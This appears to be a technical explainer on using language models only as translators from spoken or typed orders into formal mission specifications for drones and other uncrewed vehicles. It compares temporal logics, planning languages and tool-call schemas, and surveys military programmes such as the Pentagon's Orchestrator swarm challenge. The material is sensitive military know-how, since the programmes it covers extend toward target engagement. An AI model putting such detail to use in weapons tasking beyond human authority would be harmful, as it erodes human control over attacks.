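# Translating natural-language orders into formal mission specifications for uncrewed systems

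## What is a translator-only design, and what is it meant to preserve?

Uncrewed vehicles such as drones, robot boats and driverless ground vehicles carry out missions that people often set by drawing routes and zones on a map. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, let a person set the same mission with an ordinary sentence. However, a language model can return a fluent but wrong answer, and nobody can prove in advance how it will respond to every possible input.

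A translator-only design uses a language model only to convert a natural-language order into a mission specification, which states what the vehicle must and must not do in a machine-readable language with exact rules of meaning. Conventional software then checks the specification, plans the mission and carries it out. The main alternative is end-to-end control, in which one trained neural network maps instructions and sensor data directly to the vehicle's actions.

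A translator-only design is meant to preserve two properties that end-to-end control gives up. Engineers can verify the vehicle's behaviour against a written requirement, and the vehicle acts only on categories of object that somebody chose beforehand.

### One order, from speech to flight

Suppose a commander says, "Search Area B for trucks, photograph any you find, stay out of the hospital zone, and be back within 20 minutes." Speech recognition software turns the speech into text. If it transcribes "Area B" as "Area D", the vehicle will search the wrong place even if every later stage works perfectly.

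The language model receives the text along with a list of the places, objects and actions that the vehicle's software has names for. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work that follows into steps. Lifting replaces the phrases that stand for facts or actions with placeholders. Grounding links each placeholder to a specific item that the system has a name for, and the translation step assembles the formal statement. In one of the paper's warehouse examples, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become a search for the item listed as a wine glass. In the commander's order, "the hospital zone" has to become a particular outline on the map, and "back" has to become the launch point, which the order never mentions.

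A formal specification is built from predicates, also called atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the vehicle is inside Area B". Predicates can also describe things other than the vehicle. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a cup being on a table, which becomes false when somebody takes the cup away, wherever the robot is. A trace records which predicates are true at each moment of a mission, and a specification divides all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In an acceptable trace for the commander's order, the vehicle covers Area B, photographs each truck it detects there, never enters the hospital zone, and reaches the launch point before 20 minutes have passed. A trace in which the vehicle enters the hospital zone for one second is unacceptable, even if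 it meets every other requirement.

A checker examines the specification before any vehicle moves. At its simplest, it tests whether the specification follows the grammar of its formal language and uses only names on the list. It can also look for contradictions, such as a hospital zone that covers all of Area B. The planner then computes a route and timetable that meet the specification, and the autopilot, the software that holds height, speed and heading, follows them.

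The most thorough kind of check is model checking. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes it as testing a requirement against every possible execution of a system, as defined by a model. The check fails if any of those executions crosses the hospital zone, including ones that a simulation might not try.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight test of most of this chain on a commercial quadrotor. The instruction was to search three rescue areas within 60 seconds while avoiding all no-fly zones, and the site had five. A language model wrote the specification, an optimisation program computed a trajectory that satisfied it, and the drone finished its patrol in time. Both programs ran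 on computers off the vehicle and sent their results over a wireless link. The test covered one task at one mapped site, so it shows that the parts can work together but gives little evidence of how often they would succeed.

### Three designs side by side

Between translation and end-to-end control lies a design in which the language model also plans, and often replans while the vehicle is under way.

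| | Translator-only design | Language model as planner | End-to-end control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network produces | A mission specification | A sequence of actions | Steering commands or other direct actions |
| What selects the route and the steps | Conventional planning software | The language model | The trained network |
| When the network runs | Once for each order | Before the mission and often during it | Continuously |
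| What a person can inspect before launch | The specification and the plan | The initial plan, if there is one | The order itself |

In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) object to both designs that give the network more to do. They argue that calling the model at every step adds delay and exposes the vehicle to invented or malformed commands. They also argue that end-to-end networks are hard to explain, constrain and audit, because the range of possible actions is implicit in the network's weights. Their own drone software calls a language model once, and again only if a command fails. The model returns an ordered list of restricted tool calls, which are commands from a fixed list with parameters of fixed types, and ordinary software issues them one after another. A separate layer clamps altitudes to a permitted band and rejects any movement beyond a geofence. They have tried the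 software in simulation and report typical failures, but not success rates.

Their software also lets the model either translate or plan, depending on the order. The model translates "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" into two tool calls in the same sequence, without making any planning decisions. An order to search Area B does not specify a search pattern, so the model must choose one. Whether a system of tool calls counts as translator-only therefore depends on how much the order leaves open, and on whether a conventional planner or the language model supplies the missing details.

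Research on automated planning has divided along the same line. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), whose title refers to PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, contrasts using language models as planners with using them to write formal problems for a solver. The second approach separates understanding the words from solving the problem they describe. *AutoTAMP* (2023) found that translating for a formal planner beat direct planning by the model on tasks with complex geometry and timing. The models it tested are now old, but *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence as overwhelming that models deteriorate quickly at planning as problems grow. It also warns that translation does not always scale either, because a short description can unfold into an enormous formal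 problem.

A translator-only design produces a specification that software can use to check a plan from any source, including a language model. A system that turns an order directly into a list of actions has no specification to check against, however capable its model is. This argument for the design is more durable than one based on language models' weakness at planning, which may not hold because the models are improving quickly.

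### Where the boundary lies

A translator-only design restricts only the language model. The vehicle can still use other neural networks, and the software that recognises trucks in camera images will almost certainly be one. The commander can also send a new instruction mid-flight, in which case the model translates it and the checker and planner start again. The model may also describe the results to the commander afterwards, since doing so does not control the vehicle.

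The model is no longer only a translator once its output shapes the mission in some way other than by stating the order. This happens when it selects a search pattern or works out what to do after a failed step. It also happens when the model judges whether an object in an image is a truck, if the vehicle acts on the answer.

Ping and colleagues' system is a harder case. In one simulated task, the order was to reach a goal within 20 seconds while avoiding an obstacle directly in the way. The planner found that no route within the drone's speed and acceleration limits could meet both requirements. The system traced the conflict to the deadline and prompted the language model to choose which kind of requirement to relax, timing or geometry. The model selected timing, and the optimisation program calculated the extension needed, which moved the deadline to 30 seconds. The model cannot relax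 obstacle or no-fly rules, and it sets no numbers, but it still helps decide what the mission is. A commander who wants the vehicle back within 20 minutes may have a reason that appears nowhere in the order, such as another aircraft due in the same airspace.

A strict translator-only design would report any conflict and wait. LTLMoP, a mission-planning toolkit that predates today's language models, works this way. According to *Provably-correct robot control with LTLMoP, OMPL and ROS*, it produces a controller guaranteed to complete the task if that is feasible, and otherwise gives the user feedback.

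### Three meanings of "verifiable"

People who call such a system verifiable may be making any of three claims:

- The plan satisfies the specification.
- The specification says what the commander meant.
- The predicates are true when the system takes them to be true.

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, similarly separates three questions about robots in general: whether the robot understood the user, whether its actions had their intended effects, and whether its internal picture still matches reality. A formal proof shows only that the plan satisfies the specification. Software can compare the two exhaustively because both are mathematical objects. A commander's intention and a physical object such as a truck are not, so software cannot check a plan against them in the same way.

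Even that claim holds only relative to a model. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, state their guarantee for a given model of the robot, a given class of environments and a given task. Tumova and colleagues caution that many assumptions behind such methods, including perfect models, do not hold in practice. For example, if the planner's model allows for a light breeze and the vehicle meets a gale, the vehicle can arrive late even though the proof that it will be home in 20 minutes is valid for the model.

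The rescue flight shows how a specification can differ from what somebody meant. The instruction was to "search" three areas. Ping and colleagues' model produced a formula that required the drone to be inside each area at least once within the minute. A drone that cut across one corner of each area would have satisfied the formula, with a valid proof, and might have seen almost nothing.

Dennis and colleagues explicitly leave the truth of the predicates outside their proof. They prove that the decision-making program never *believes* that something bad happens, and so never deliberately picks an option it believes is unsafe, but they do not try to prove that nothing bad will ever happen. Their model checker runs through all combinations of incoming perceptions, so the result holds for any sensor input. They describe the guarantee as "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its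 external effects". Applied to the commander's order, a proof of this kind could show that the vehicle photographs every object in Area B that its software labels a truck, but not that the software labels every truck or that none of the photographs are of buses. Evidence on those points has to come from tests and field trials, and evidence about the commander's meaning has to come from asking the commander.

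### The claim about target classes

A target class is a category of object, such as "truck", that a system is built to recognise and may be told to act on. A translator-only design is meant to keep these classes fixed. Its specification language has a finite list of object names, and a checker rejects any statement that uses a name not on the list. If the list includes "truck" but not "ambulance", no phrasing of an order and no error by the language model can produce a valid specification to look for ambulances. Adding "ambulance" requires a deliberate change to the software, which an organisation can review and record. An end-to-end network that accepts free text may have no such list, and its response to an unfamiliar noun depends on its training.

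Uysal and colleagues describe their set of actions as fixed, open to inspection and separate from the model's weights. Their test orders mentioned only people, cars, benches, traffic lights and fire hydrants, but only because the simulator had no other suitable objects. The same software can take detections from either a conventional detector or a vision-language model, a network that describes images in words. Fixing the list of actions therefore does not fix the list of target classes, which somebody has to restrict separately in both the vocabulary and the detector. Even a closed list of names does not determine which words the translator will map to "truck" or which objects the detector will label as one.

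### Commanding by grammar

The division of labour is older than language models. In the late 2000s, Kress-Gazit and colleagues were automatically generating robot controllers from tasks written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. Few people can write temporal logic, so the LTLMoP toolkit accepted "structured English", sentences from a defined grammar that a rule-based parser turned into formulas. The grammar covered goals, prohibitions, conditions and a few spatial words such as "between" and "near".

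This made translation predictable but put the burden on the user. Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023) note in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* that people had to know the particular grammar, which can feel unnatural. Lignos, Raman and colleagues, some of whom developed LTLMoP, add in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* that users still needed to understand many details of the logic and of how the software built a controller from it.

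Lignos and colleagues replaced the grammar with a general-purpose English parser and a large database of verbs. They tested the system on 14 people, who typed commands to a simulated robot in a search-and-rescue game without being told what it could understand. All 14 completed the game, though players had to do little beyond moving between rooms and defusing bombs. The system understood 526 of the 559 commands analysed, or 94 percent. The researchers had excluded another 69 commands, including typing errors, jokes and needless repeats of commands that had already failed. With those included, the system understood 84 percent. Some of the failures involved very plain English. The parser took "Rescue" in "Rescue the hostages" for a noun, the system had no action attached to "walk", and it could not work out what "it" meant in "If you see a bomb, defuse it". The commander's "photograph any you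 find" relies on the same kind of back-reference.

Researchers then turned to translators that learn from examples. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on just over 700 English commands, the largest collection of its kind they knew of. They reported that handling kinds of formula absent from the training data remained an open problem. Large language models, already trained on a broad range of English, loosened the limits on vocabulary and phrasing but also removed a safeguard. When the parser of Lignos and colleagues could not resolve a pronoun, it reported the word and specified no action, whereas a language model given the same sentence will usually return a formula, even if it is wrong.

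## Which armed forces and companies are building such systems?

The largest publicly known effort is a Pentagon contest, running since January 2026 with up to $100 million in prizes, for software that turns spoken or typed orders into instructions for mixed fleets of uncrewed vehicles. OpenAI reportedly has a role in translating the orders. Primordial Labs, an American start-up, has supplied voice-control software to the US Army, and a Russian centre presented a system in October 2026. Public accounts of these systems describe their purpose in far more detail than their workings, and leave out details that academic groups normally report, such as the translator's formal language and error rate.

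### The Orchestrator challenge

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) asked for a layer of technology that can translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic [touch] input into machine execution". The software has to work with vehicles of any make. According to NextGen Defense, entrants supply only software, which must run on the military's existing vehicles with little modification.

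Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wants to use drones in large numbers, but its commanders cannot spare an operator for each one. An earlier programme, Replicator, set out to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly and missed a delivery goal in August 2025. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator's work.

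Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) includes two sample orders from the guidance to industry. The first, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", would fit a restricted tool call because it contains an action, a list of vehicles and a named formation (a diagonal line). It lacks only the spacing, which a default value could supply.

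The second order is harder to translate. It tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Temporal logic can express waiting until something happens, and Line Bravo can be a line on the map. But the order doesn't set a battery limit, define a threat, or specify what the vehicles should do once one crosses the line. An officer could settle these points beforehand with standing rules. If the language model settles them, it is adding to the order as well as translating it.

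The guidance also requires the software to work over an intermittent radio link, and warns that it may eventually have to run without cloud access. Enemy jamming could cut the vehicles off from their operators, so Breaking Defense expects the orchestrator to adapt its plan to new information by itself. A translator-only design can do this if a conventional planner makes the changes, but jamming could still block new orders. The guidance adds that operators must see a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control".

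Entrants had to apply by 25 January and be ready to start testing within 10 days of selection. The contest has "sprints" of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one is eliminated. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month timetable with five phases, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include target acquisition and engagement (finding and attacking targets), so the translated orders may eventually include attacks as well as searches and formations.

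The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, gave an update on the challenge on 19 November 2026, ten months after its launch. Newsroom America's summary, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), lists no winners or test scores. The department promises to publish results when the challenge is complete.

### What the entrants would supply

OpenAI has partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon selected for the contest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions for the drones. They said it would not operate the swarm, be involved in weapons integration or have targeting authority. DroneDJ (2026), citing Bloomberg, names Applied Intuition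 as the leader of one bid and describes OpenAI's part as the "mission control" element.

As described, this is very close to a translator-only design. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, who described what the companies intended in February, before most of the testing. "Digital instructions" could mean a checkable formula or a bare list of commands.

A translation model can influence which targets are attacked even when it has no targeting authority. When a commander orders a search for trucks, the model supplies the term that tells the rest of the system what to look for. If it supplies the wrong class or area, the person with authority over the attack may be looking at the wrong objects from the start, though that person can still refuse to attack.

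SpaceX and xAI, Elon Musk's rocket and AI companies, announced a merger in early February 2026 and also entered the contest. The Decoder reports that they are collaborating on the entire project, so they would supply the coordination of the swarm as well as the translation. Their language model could still be limited to translation, because a single company can keep its model separate from its planner. Splitting the work between two companies does not guarantee that separation, since they can connect their products so loosely that the model ends up making planning decisions. It does at least force them to agree on an interface, which an outside examiner could then inspect.

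According to The Decoder, several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were worried about putting generative AI into weapons platforms. They stressed that it should translate commands and not control how drones behave. This is the principle of a translator-only design, but it was the officials' view, and the published accounts of the guidance do not make it a condition of entry. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, aims to deploy AI agents widely across the battlefield.

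Two other developers of large language models submitted proposals. Google's was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology. Its demands included a guarantee that nobody would use its AI to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

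### Anura

Soldiers have had Primordial Labs' product, Anura, since before the Orchestrator challenge began. At a demonstration in Virginia in early 2025, an operator with a headset and a push-to-talk radio told a small quadcopter to climb 125 feet and then move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. Lee Ritholtz, the company's chief executive, told Military Times (2025) that Anura identifies the speaker's intent, breaks it into a sequence of instructions for the robot, tracks their progress and can change them while the robot carries them out. He called it "a wrap around other people's autonomy", meaning it relies on the software each vehicle already has.

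Ritholtz also said that Anura used no large language models and ran entirely on local hardware. If so, it translated orders without such a model, as the rule-based parser in LTLMoP had done years earlier. He dismissed older voice systems that depend on memorised phrases and said that Anura's users could express an order in many ways, but he did not explain how the software interprets them. Anura may have changed since. *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* (Szondy, 2026) describes it as offline voice AI, but small language models can also run offline, so the description does not establish whether Anura uses one.

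Ritholtz also said that users can refer to things that emerge during a mission, so an order can mention objects that the vehicle has found since the mission began. The target classes can still be fixed, because a truck detected mid-flight is a new object in a class that somebody chose beforehand. He did not say whether Anura can also accept an unfamiliar class.

There is better evidence that the Army uses Anura than that the software performs well. Roaten reported in *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units* that Army special operations soldiers were already commanding drones with it in early 2025. The company planned trials on three types of small drone with units of the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division. A company spokesperson said the Army had at least 8,000 licences that year for experiments, testing and training, but this figure does not show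 how many soldiers use the software.

The Army is also paying for development. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an April 2026 award to Primordial Labs, worth up to $1,899,925 over one year, for "Voice Command Autonomy" in formations that combine soldiers and machines. The contract is evidence of the Army's interest that doesn't come from the company, but it doesn't show how often Anura misinterprets orders.

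On 7 October 2026 Primordial Labs (2026) announced a master teaming agreement with General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank. *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* (Singsit, 2026) describes it more modestly as an agreement to explore the technology's use on combat vehicles. *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (Łysoń, 2026), an article on a Polish technology site, lists the candidates as the Abrams, the Stryker troop carrier and the future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle. New vehicles have more electronics and fewer people to operate them. The XM30 will have a crew of two, one fewer than the vehicle it replaces, and the next Abrams will have a crew of three instead of four.

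Much of what Anura would do in these vehicles is unrelated to uncrewed missions, such as changing radio networks, selecting a camera or preparing a report. A crew member could also use it to send out an uncrewed vehicle, for example with an order to follow vehicle seven from the south-east at 50 metres. That order contains everything a restricted tool call would need: an action, an object to follow, a direction and a distance.

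Łysoń reports that the first uses will exclude firing weapons and operating fire-control systems directly. Public accounts do not specify whether the companies will enforce this by leaving those commands off the list that Anura can issue. This restriction may change, as Łysoń also describes separate Army work on driving vehicles by voice, with requirements that include changing position after firing and controlling where the turret points.

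### A Russian system with a confirmation step

Ushkuynik, a Russian research and production centre, presented a voice-controlled system for groups of air and ground drones at a congress in St Petersburg in October 2026. *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* (Миронов, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster Vesti, describes how it works. An operator speaks or types an order into an application, which recognises and checks it. The system then analyses whether the vehicles can carry out the task and divides the mission among several of them. The mission starts only after the operator confirms.

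The operator confirms the mission after the system has allocated the work, so they could in principle review a complete plan and not just a transcript. If the software mistakes "Area B" for "Area D", the operator could spot the error if the screen shows the search area on a map, but not if it only shows a message that the mission is ready. The feasibility check would not catch this error if the vehicles were able to search Area D. The check may not be formal, since a simple comparison of distance with battery charge would also fit the description. Ushkuynik's own representative gave this account and did not mention a language model.

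### How close the known systems come

| System | Form of the translated order | Operator's confirmation | Main basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's part in the Orchestrator challenge | "Digital instructions"; format not reported | Not reported | Anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg |
| SpaceX and xAI's entry | Not reported | Not reported | Press reports summarised by The Decoder |
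| Anura | A sequence of instructions; format not reported | Not reported | Company statements and demonstrations to the press |
| Ushkuynik's system | Not reported | Required before the mission starts | The developer's representative, quoted by Миронов |

A blank in this table does not mean that a system lacks the feature. Anura may well have a confirmation step, for example. Companies also have commercial and military reasons not to publish their formats.

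None of these accounts establishes that a system is translator-only. The reports on OpenAI indicate that other software would run the mission, but do not specify whether a check could reject the model's output. Миронов's account of the Russian system includes a check, but does not identify what interprets the order or what plans the mission. Anura builds the sequence of instructions and revises it during the mission, so it does some planning, possibly in a component separate from the one that handles language.

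Short public descriptions are a poor guide to which component decides what. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a different experiment, Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three others in a strike on simulated tanks. The narrator said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts can be true if the leader drone was locating targets the operator had already chosen, but someone hearing only the narration would reasonably conclude that the drone had chosen them.

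## Which formal languages can express a mission, and what can be checked in each?

Each kind of formal language captures different parts of an order and allows different checks before launch. Public accounts of the military systems leave out the format of the translated order. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) compares four ways of writing robot missions and concludes that no standard or widely accepted one exists.

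### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of steps, at each of which every predicate is either true or false. Its formulas join predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and add four operators about time:

| Operator | Name | When it holds at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at the following step |
| p U q | until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that one |
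| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step |

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. Tumova and colleagues define F p as "true U p" and G p as ¬F¬p. Since p and q can stand for whole formulas, the operators can be nested. For example, GF p means that p recurs for ever, and G(p → F q) means that q follows every occurrence of p.

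The commander's order, without its time limit, becomes:

F(searched ∧ home) ∧ G ¬hospital ∧ G(truck → F photo)

The specification requires that at some step the vehicle has searched Area B and is at the launch point, that it is never in the hospital zone, and that a photograph follows every detection of a truck. The predicate "searched" becomes true when the vehicle has covered Area B and stays true from then on. If it were true only during the search, the vehicle would have to be searching Area B and sitting at the launch point at the same moment. The two predicates must hold at the same step because the vehicle starts at the launch point, so it would satisfy F home ("at some step the vehicle is at the launch point") before it took off.

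Plain LTL does not measure the time between events. A vehicle would satisfy this formula even if it came home a week later or photographed a truck an hour after finding it. If the software samples the mission once a second, each X advances one second, and "home within three seconds" becomes home ∨ X home ∨ XX home ∨ XXX home. A 20-minute limit written this way has 1,201 alternatives. Under another common convention, which Tumova and colleagues use, a new step begins only when some predicate changes, so X has no fixed duration and cannot be used to count seconds.

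Whoever sets up the language also has to decide what counts as a predicate. "Stay out of the hospital zone" can become G ¬hospital, where a map defines "hospital" and the checker can test every position against it. It can also become a single predicate such as avoid(hospital), but a checker can do much less with that, since the formula doesn't show what avoiding consists of. English and colleagues deliberately include an "avoid" action like this in their search-and-rescue data to test whether translators confuse predicates with operators.

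### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) puts time limits on the operators and builds its predicates from measurements. With times in seconds, the commander's order becomes:

F[0,1200](searched ∧ home) ∧ G[0,1200] ¬hospital ∧ G[0,1200](truck → F[0,30] photo)

The return clause now has a 20-minute deadline, and each photograph must be taken within 30 seconds of the detection. The commander didn't specify the 30-second limit, so somebody has to choose it.

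The formula's ban on the hospital zone expires after 1,200 seconds, so a vehicle running late could then cross the zone without breaking that clause. An engineer would probably give the ban no end time. If "truck" stays true for as long as a truck is in view, the photo clause requires a new photograph at least every 30 seconds, so "truck" should be true only at the moment of a new detection. If two trucks appear together, one photograph satisfies the clause, because it doesn't link photographs to particular trucks.

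An STL predicate is a measurement compared with a threshold. "Home" might mean that 5 minus the distance to the launch point in metres is at least zero. The measurement gives a margin as well as a yes or no, and STL combines the margins into one number, the robustness score ρ, by these rules:

```
ρ(predicate, t)   = the predicate's margin at time t
ρ(¬φ, t)          = −ρ(φ, t)
ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t)       = min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
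ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t)       = max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
ρ(F[a,b] φ, t)    = max of ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b
ρ(G[a,b] φ, t)    = min of ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b
ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t)  = max, for s from t+a to t+b, of
                    min( ρ(ψ, s), min of ρ(φ, r) for r from t to s )
```

A positive score means that the mission satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it does not. In an example from *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017), a signal takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the predicate is that its square is at most 10. The margin at each step is 10 minus the square. At steps 0 to 3 the margins are 10, 9, 6 and 1, so "always" over those steps scores 1, the minimum. At steps 4 to 6 they are −6, −15 and −26, so "eventually" over those steps scores −6, the maximum.

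For the commander's order, the rules give nested minimums and maximums:

```
ρ = min( max over t in [0,1200] of min( searched(t), home(t) ),
         min over t in [0,1200] of −hospital(t),
         min over t in [0,1200] of max( −truck(t),

max over s in [t,t+30] of photo(s) ) )
```

Suppose "hospital" measures how many metres the vehicle is inside the zone, and predicates with no natural measurement score 100 when true and −100 when false. A vehicle that finishes its search scores 40 on the hospital clause for passing no closer than 40 metres to the zone, 100 on the photo clause for photographing every truck on time, and 3 on the return clause for landing 2 metres from the launch point. The whole mission scores 3, the lowest of these. If the vehicle instead goes 10 metres into the hospital zone, the mission scores −10, however well the rest goes.

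The score depends on the chosen units, since metres, percentages of ground covered and a detector's confidence all enter the same minimum. It also ignores spare time, so a vehicle that returns with one second left scores the same as one with five minutes left. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a separate score for spare time, based on how long each predicate keeps its truth value before or after a given moment.

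Even "until" has no single agreed meaning. In Tumova and colleagues' definition of satisfying a formula, "p until q" requires p to hold up to the moment q becomes true, but p need not hold at that moment. Ping and colleagues require p at that moment as well. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires p only from the start of the time window. If a vehicle is ordered to keep radio silence until it reaches Area B and starts transmitting at the instant it arrives, it satisfies the first definition but violates the other two. The translator, the checker and the planner therefore have to use the same definition.

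### Versions for missions that end

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but a mission ends when the vehicle lands. A finite recording therefore cannot show that a vehicle has violated "eventually home" if it might still return later.

Co-safe LTL is the part of LTL whose formulas a finite stretch of the mission is enough to satisfy. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, use it to check plans for farm robots. Their grammar keeps "next", "until" and "eventually", drops "always", and allows "not" only in front of a single predicate. It cannot express G ¬hospital, but it can express a ban that lasts until the mission is over:

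(¬hospital ∧ (¬truck ∨ F photo)) U (searched ∧ home)

For most missions, this is closer to what people mean than a permanent ban. The vehicle can still take its photographs after it returns home.

LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, avoids that problem. It keeps all of LTL's operators but applies them to a sequence with a last step. "Always" means at every step up to the last, and "eventually" means by the last step, so every photograph has to be taken before the mission ends. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) point out that "not (next p)" and "next (not p)" no longer mean the same thing, because "next p" is false at the last step, where no next step exists.

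Software can turn any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that processes the mission step by step. The photo clause needs only two states, "no photo pending" and "photo pending". A detection without a photograph moves the machine to "photo pending", and a photograph moves it back. The mission satisfies the clause if the machine finishes in "no photo pending". *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) uses such automata to monitor constraints in robot planning.

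GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, suits patrols and other tasks that repeat. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its central form as:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

The left side contains assumptions about the world, and the right side contains the vehicle's goals. An example is "if the weather keeps clearing, keep returning to Area B and to the launch point". A full specification also includes starting conditions and rules for each step, and the hospital ban would be one of those rules. One-off goals and debts need extra predicates that act as memory, such as "searched" or "photo owed". The photo debt then becomes the goal GF ¬photo_owed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' robot controllers used this form.

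### Planning problems and behaviour trees

The temporal logics describe which missions are acceptable but not what the vehicle can do. The planning language PDDL describes both. A domain file lists each action with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. For example, photographing truck_1 requires the vehicle to be near truck_1 and makes photographed(truck_1) true. A problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. PDDL 3.0 also allows constraints on the whole course of the plan, such as never entering the hospital zone. According to De Giacomo and Vardi, these constraints are based on LTLf.

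PDDL names individual objects, so a PDDL goal can require a photograph of each truck, which the LTL and STL formulas above cannot do. But the problem file has to list the trucks, and nobody knows which trucks are in Area B before the search. The system therefore has to write a new problem after each detection or use a planner that prepares branches for what the vehicle might find.

Behaviour trees, which game developers invented to control characters, are closer to a program. Software sends a signal called a tick from the top of the tree many times a second, and each node that receives it reports success, failure or "running". Filippone and colleagues describe the main types of node:

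- A condition node tests a statement and reports success or failure.
- An action node carries out a skill, such as flying to a point, and can also report that it is still running.
- A sequence node ticks its children in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback node ticks its children in order and stops at the first that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if all of them fail.

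One tree for the commander's order is:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: only just enough time left to fly home?
│   └── Action:    fly home, avoiding the hospital zone
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: truck in view that has no photograph yet?
│   └── Action:    photograph it
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: Area B searched?
│   └── Action:    fly home, avoiding the hospital zone
└── Action:        fly the search pattern, avoiding the hospital zone
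```

The order of the branches sets the priorities. The time branch comes first, so this vehicle will abandon a truck to get home, although the commander never expressed that preference. The hospital zone has no branch because a condition node could detect the vehicle in the zone only after it had entered. The ban therefore has to be built into the flight actions, and a reader can't verify it from the tree alone. If the camera fails, the photograph action reports failure and the fallback moves on to the next branch. The vehicle then finishes its search without the picture, so the mission violates the photo clause even though the tree works as designed.

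A checker can confirm that a behaviour tree has the right structure and uses only known actions. To check what the tree will do, Zuzuárregui and Carpin convert plans with the structure of a behaviour tree into Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN, and test them against a co-safe formula. Such a conversion has to fix the exact meaning of every node. Ghzouli, Berger and Johnsen (2020), in *Behavior Trees in Action*, studied trees in real robotics projects and found the language "not fully specified", with some projects extending it for a single model. Two programs can therefore run the same tree differently. Building the tree from a formula avoids some of this ambiguity, and *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas* (2023) gives a method for goals that a robot achieves in sequence.

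### Restricted tool calls

A restricted tool call is the simplest of these forms. A schema lists the parameters of each command, with their types and permitted values. A schema for searching an area might be:

```
{
  "name": "search_area",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "area":         {"type": "string",  "enum": ["A", "B", "C"]},
      "target":       {"type": "string",  "enum": ["truck", "car", "boat"]},
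      "altitude_m":   {"type": "number",  "minimum": 30, "maximum": 120},
      "time_limit_s": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 60, "maximum": 900},
      "photograph":   {"type": "boolean"}
    },
    "required": ["area", "target", "altitude_m", "time_limit_s", "photograph"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a closed list of values. A call to search Area D, or to fly at 500 metres, does not fit the schema.

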